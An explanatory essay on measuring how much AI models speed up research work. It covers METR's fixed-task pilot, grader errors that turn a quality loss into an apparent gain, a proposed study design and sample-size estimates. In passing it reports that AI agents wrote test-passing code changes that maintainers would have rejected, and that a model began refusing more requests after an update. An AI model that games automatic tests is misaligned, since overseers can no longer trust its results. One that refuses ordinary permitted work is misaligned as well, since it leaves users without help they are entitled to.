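Companies rarely give a new tool to everyone at once, and one specialist told Paskov and colleagues that researchers could make more use of these staggered launches. Researchers can also study a sudden loss of access. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off Claude Fable 5, and for about two and a half weeks, people who had been using it in Claude Code mostly went back to Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) describes a study of the effect by Yining Hua of Harvard, which found that the rate at which developers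 merged work barely changed. Five model upgrades in 2026 didn't reliably raise that rate, but starting to use a coding agent made a much larger difference.

Developers couldn't avoid this experiment by refusing to work without Fable 5, so it didn't have the selection effect METR found. But merged changes are a rough measure of output. If work was already waiting for reviewers, slower coding might not reduce the number of merges within two and a half weeks. The finding therefore doesn't rule out that Fable 5 was better than Opus 4.8 for research.

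### One task, two models

In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud describe a pilot that randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

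This design avoids several problems of the earlier trials. All participants had a capable model, so people who dislike working without AI had less reason to decline to take part. They also all had the same task, so they couldn't withhold the tasks where AI helps most or switch to work that AI makes easy.

Counting active time also helps with agents, because people don't have to decide whether waiting counts as work. But active time leaves out the wait and the cost of computing. A model that works alone for two days after a five-minute instruction would look extremely fast, even if the researcher needed the answer that afternoon.

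The 1.8 compares the times needed to reach the same result, and comparing results after the same time could give a quite different figure. Suppose people with the older model spend eight hours making a script run 3 times as fast. People with the newer model reach that point in 4.4 hours, then run out of easy improvements and end the eight hours with a script that runs 3.2 times as fast. The speed-up in the work is still 1.8, but the final script is only 7% faster. The 1.8 is more useful to someone who would stop once the script was fast enough, and the 7% to someone who would use all eight hours anyway.

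Opus 4.6 was already a strong coding model, so the pilot measured the gain from one model to the next, not the gain over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 had made people twice as fast on this task, the total speed-up would be 2 × 1.8 = 3.6. Multiplying speed-ups this way works only if both comparisons use the same task, the same target and similar people.

The pilot's score was objective, since a persuasive explanation can't make a script run faster. A task like this still needs a rule that the faster script must train an equally good model, because an automatic test can miss things that matter. METR's *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish index of its research notes, lists a finding that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing changes that recent AI agents wrote for a popular coding benchmark.

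Speeding up a script is also a research task on which AI should do especially well, because the person or the agent can try a change, time it and try again, perhaps dozens of times a day. The 1.8 figure is therefore reasonable evidence about this kind of engineering work, but weak evidence about choosing a research question or judging an argument.

### Testing each new model

A single study soon goes out of date. One proposal is to repeat fixed-task tests every few months, with about 50 tasks that each take a person with AI about an hour. Its estimated cost is roughly $10,000 per new model, enough for one engineer per task at $200 an hour. Two or three engineers per task would give a better estimate and cost two or three times as much. Tasks that need specialists, for example in AI research, might cost ten times as much. Each task also needs new engineers every round, because people will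 be faster at a task they have already done.

Comparing a new model's results with the old model's results from the previous round could be misleading. A specialist interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that people become more familiar with AI within six months, so a difference between rounds could come from more experienced users as well as a better model. Testing both models in the same round would solve this but roughly double the cost. Researchers also need a fixed version of each model, since updates can change a model's behavior. Another specialist had seen a model start to refuse more requests after an update.

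The choice of tasks may bias the results more than the choice of participants. The proposed tasks are economically important, fairly hard and easy to grade. AI companies have strong reasons to train their models on this kind of work, so the measured speed-up will probably be larger than the speed-up across everything researchers do. Tasks also become less relevant over time. Engineers now leave most of the simple parts of websites to AI, so a test on those parts would measure time saved on work that people hardly do by hand any more.

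Giving the same tasks to AI alone can show whether the person still contributes anything. If AI alone does as well as a person with AI, the person is no longer improving the result. Anthropic made this kind of comparison when it later had Claude do the programming in Project Fetch without a team. On conceptual questions, the comparison would show whether researchers catch the AI's mistakes or pass them on, but only if the graders can recognise those mistakes.

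### When graders turn a loss into a gain

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to write philosophical arguments with or without AI, and experts accept or reject each argument. The figures below are invented.

| | Unaided | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments that are sound | 60% | 50% |
| Sound arguments that graders accept | 90% | 90% |
| Flawed arguments that graders accept | 20% | 50% |
| All arguments that graders accept | 62% | 70% |

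The last row combines the others:

unaided: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

with AI: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

AI lowered the share of sound arguments by 10 percentage points, but the study reports an 8-point gain. Although assignment was random and the graders applied the same standard to everyone, they were worse at noticing flaws in AI-aided arguments, perhaps because AI had made those arguments more fluent. About 36% of the AI-aided arguments they accepted were flawed, compared with 13% of the unaided ones.

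Adding participants would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong answer, and adding graders could make the error larger. If three graders vote independently, the majority accepts 97.2% of the sound arguments and 10.4% of the flawed unaided ones, but it still accepts 50% of the flawed AI-aided arguments because each grader is guessing. Overall acceptance becomes 62.5% without AI and 73.6% with it, so the false gain grows from 8 percentage points to 11.

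Researchers can correct the result if they know how often graders make each kind of mistake. Let A be the share of all arguments that graders accept, a the share of sound ones they accept, and f the share of flawed ones they accept. The share that is really sound, c, is then:

c = (A − f) / (a − f)

Without AI, this puts the share of sound arguments at (0.62 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 60%. With AI, it gives (0.70 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 50%, the true figure. But f has to be measured on the same kind of work it is applied to. Someone who measured f only on unaided arguments and used 20% for both groups would wrongly conclude that AI had raised the share of sound arguments from 60% to 71%.

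### A design for conceptual work

To estimate those error rates, a study of conceptual work must include some arguments whose quality the researchers already know. The design below combines methods from several fields and is not itself a published protocol. The table shows which parts have a precedent.

| Part of the design | Problem it addresses | Precedent or basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | People switch to tasks that AI makes cheap | The biology trial and METR's pilot |
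| Random access to AI | The groups differ from the start | The biology trial |
| Answers rewritten in one style | Graders recognise AI writing | Synthesis, based on a weakness of LMCA |
| Several expert graders | One person's taste or carelessness decides the score | LMCA |
| Some questions with withheld answers | Nobody knows how often graders accept flawed work | Synthesis, based on experiments with known answers |
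| Planted errors | As above | Tests of reviewers at the *BMJ* and of AI systems |
| Regrading months later | First impressions don't last | Synthesis, based on the Stanford study of research ideas |
| Participants' own estimates | Self-reports may be wrong | METR's first programming trial |

Participants could receive an argument and have up to eight hours to write the strongest objection to it or explain why it succeeds. The arguments should be new, so that a model can't repeat a published answer. Participants could submit early, and researchers would record both the time they took and the quality of their answer. Time alone would be misleading, because someone who accepts the AI's first plausible answer will finish quickly.

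The researchers would know the answers to some of the questions but withhold them from participants and graders. These questions could be arguments with a hidden logical error, or puzzles that look philosophical but have a provable solution. Graders wouldn't know which questions these were, so they would judge them like any others. The researchers could then calculate a and f separately for people with and without AI.

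Planted errors provide a second estimate of f. They are easier to produce than questions with known answers, but if experts spot them more easily than AI's own mistakes, the estimate will be too low and AI-aided work will look better than it is. The withheld-answer questions avoid this problem because the mistakes come from the participants and their AI, but questions with provable answers may not resemble those without.

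An editor would rewrite all the answers to a similar length and style before the experts saw them. The editor might accidentally repair or damage an argument, so each participant should confirm that the new version preserves their meaning. Sending a few of the original answers to other graders would show how much style affects the scores. The researchers should also ask graders to guess which answers involved AI. If the guesses are much better than chance, the rewriting hasn't hidden the source.

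The graders would first work alone, using ratings like those in LMCA, then discuss large disagreements. They should also look for objections that none of the answers mention. For now, the graders should be people, because Newsroom America reports that models are still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing experts with different training would make a shared mistake less likely, though still possible.

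Several months later, some of the same experts and some new ones would grade the answers again, taking into account any objections raised since then. As in the Stanford study, the main result would be the difference between the two groups' drops in score. A larger drop for AI-aided answers would suggest that the first grading had favoured them.

Participants would also estimate their own results more than once, because their views can change during a study. In the biology trial, Hong and colleagues asked participants about AI in week 2 and again in week 8. Those who had it became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Asking about speed and value separately, as METR did in its survey, would also show which one people misjudge.

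This design can't detect a flaw that every expert overlooks and that doesn't appear in any of the questions with known answers. The correction is therefore a minimum, and the true share of sound work in either group could be lower than the corrected estimate.

### How many people it would take

Times vary so widely between people that a small study can easily miss a real speed-up. Researchers usually compare the logarithms of the times, because a speed-up multiplies time instead of subtracting from it. Let σ be the standard deviation of log time within each group, and r the speed-up they want to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs:

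n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (ln r)²

If σ is 0.8, someone who is one standard deviation slower than the typical person takes about 2.2 times as long. That seems realistic for difficult technical work, though times for conceptual work could vary more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that an error as large as the spread between people would change METR's time horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the horizons are proportional to people's times, that corresponds to a σ of about 0.83.

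| Speed-up to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 303 |
| 1.5 times | 62 |
| 1.8 times | 30 |
| 2 times | 21 |

Detecting a 1.5-fold speed-up would therefore take 124 people in total. At the $150 an hour METR paid in its first trial, eight hours from each would cost about $149,000, not including pay for graders. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with specialists had a median of 110 participants. With two equal groups and the same variation in times, a study of that size could reliably detect only speed-ups of about 1.5-fold or more.

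A study needs fewer people if each person answers several questions. Suppose half of the variation in log time comes from lasting differences between people. If everyone answers four questions, 39 people per group are enough. If everyone answers two of the four with AI and two without, about 16 people are enough in total, as long as AI speeds everyone up by the same factor. Having each person work both with and without AI is safer with fixed questions than it was in METR's follow-up, because people can't choose which questions to submit. They may still put less effort into the questions they have to answer without AI, or use an idea from the AI on a later question.

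Changes in quality are much harder to detect. With perfect graders, detecting a fall from 60% sound arguments to 50% would take about 385 arguments per group. With the graders in the example, it would take about 1,400, even if the researchers knew the graders' error rates exactly. In practice, they would have to estimate those rates. If they had only 50 AI-aided arguments with known flaws to test the graders on, that alone would make the estimated share of sound AI-aided arguments uncertain by about 17 percentage points in either direction.

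Ratings on a scale contain more information than a yes or no, so they would reduce these numbers, but they would need a similar correction for graders' errors. With yes-or-no grading, 62 people per group writing four arguments each would produce 248 arguments per group. Even if those arguments were all independent, the study could reliably detect only a fall of about 24 points. It would therefore have a good chance of finding a 1.5-fold speed-up and missing the 10-point loss of quality that came with it.
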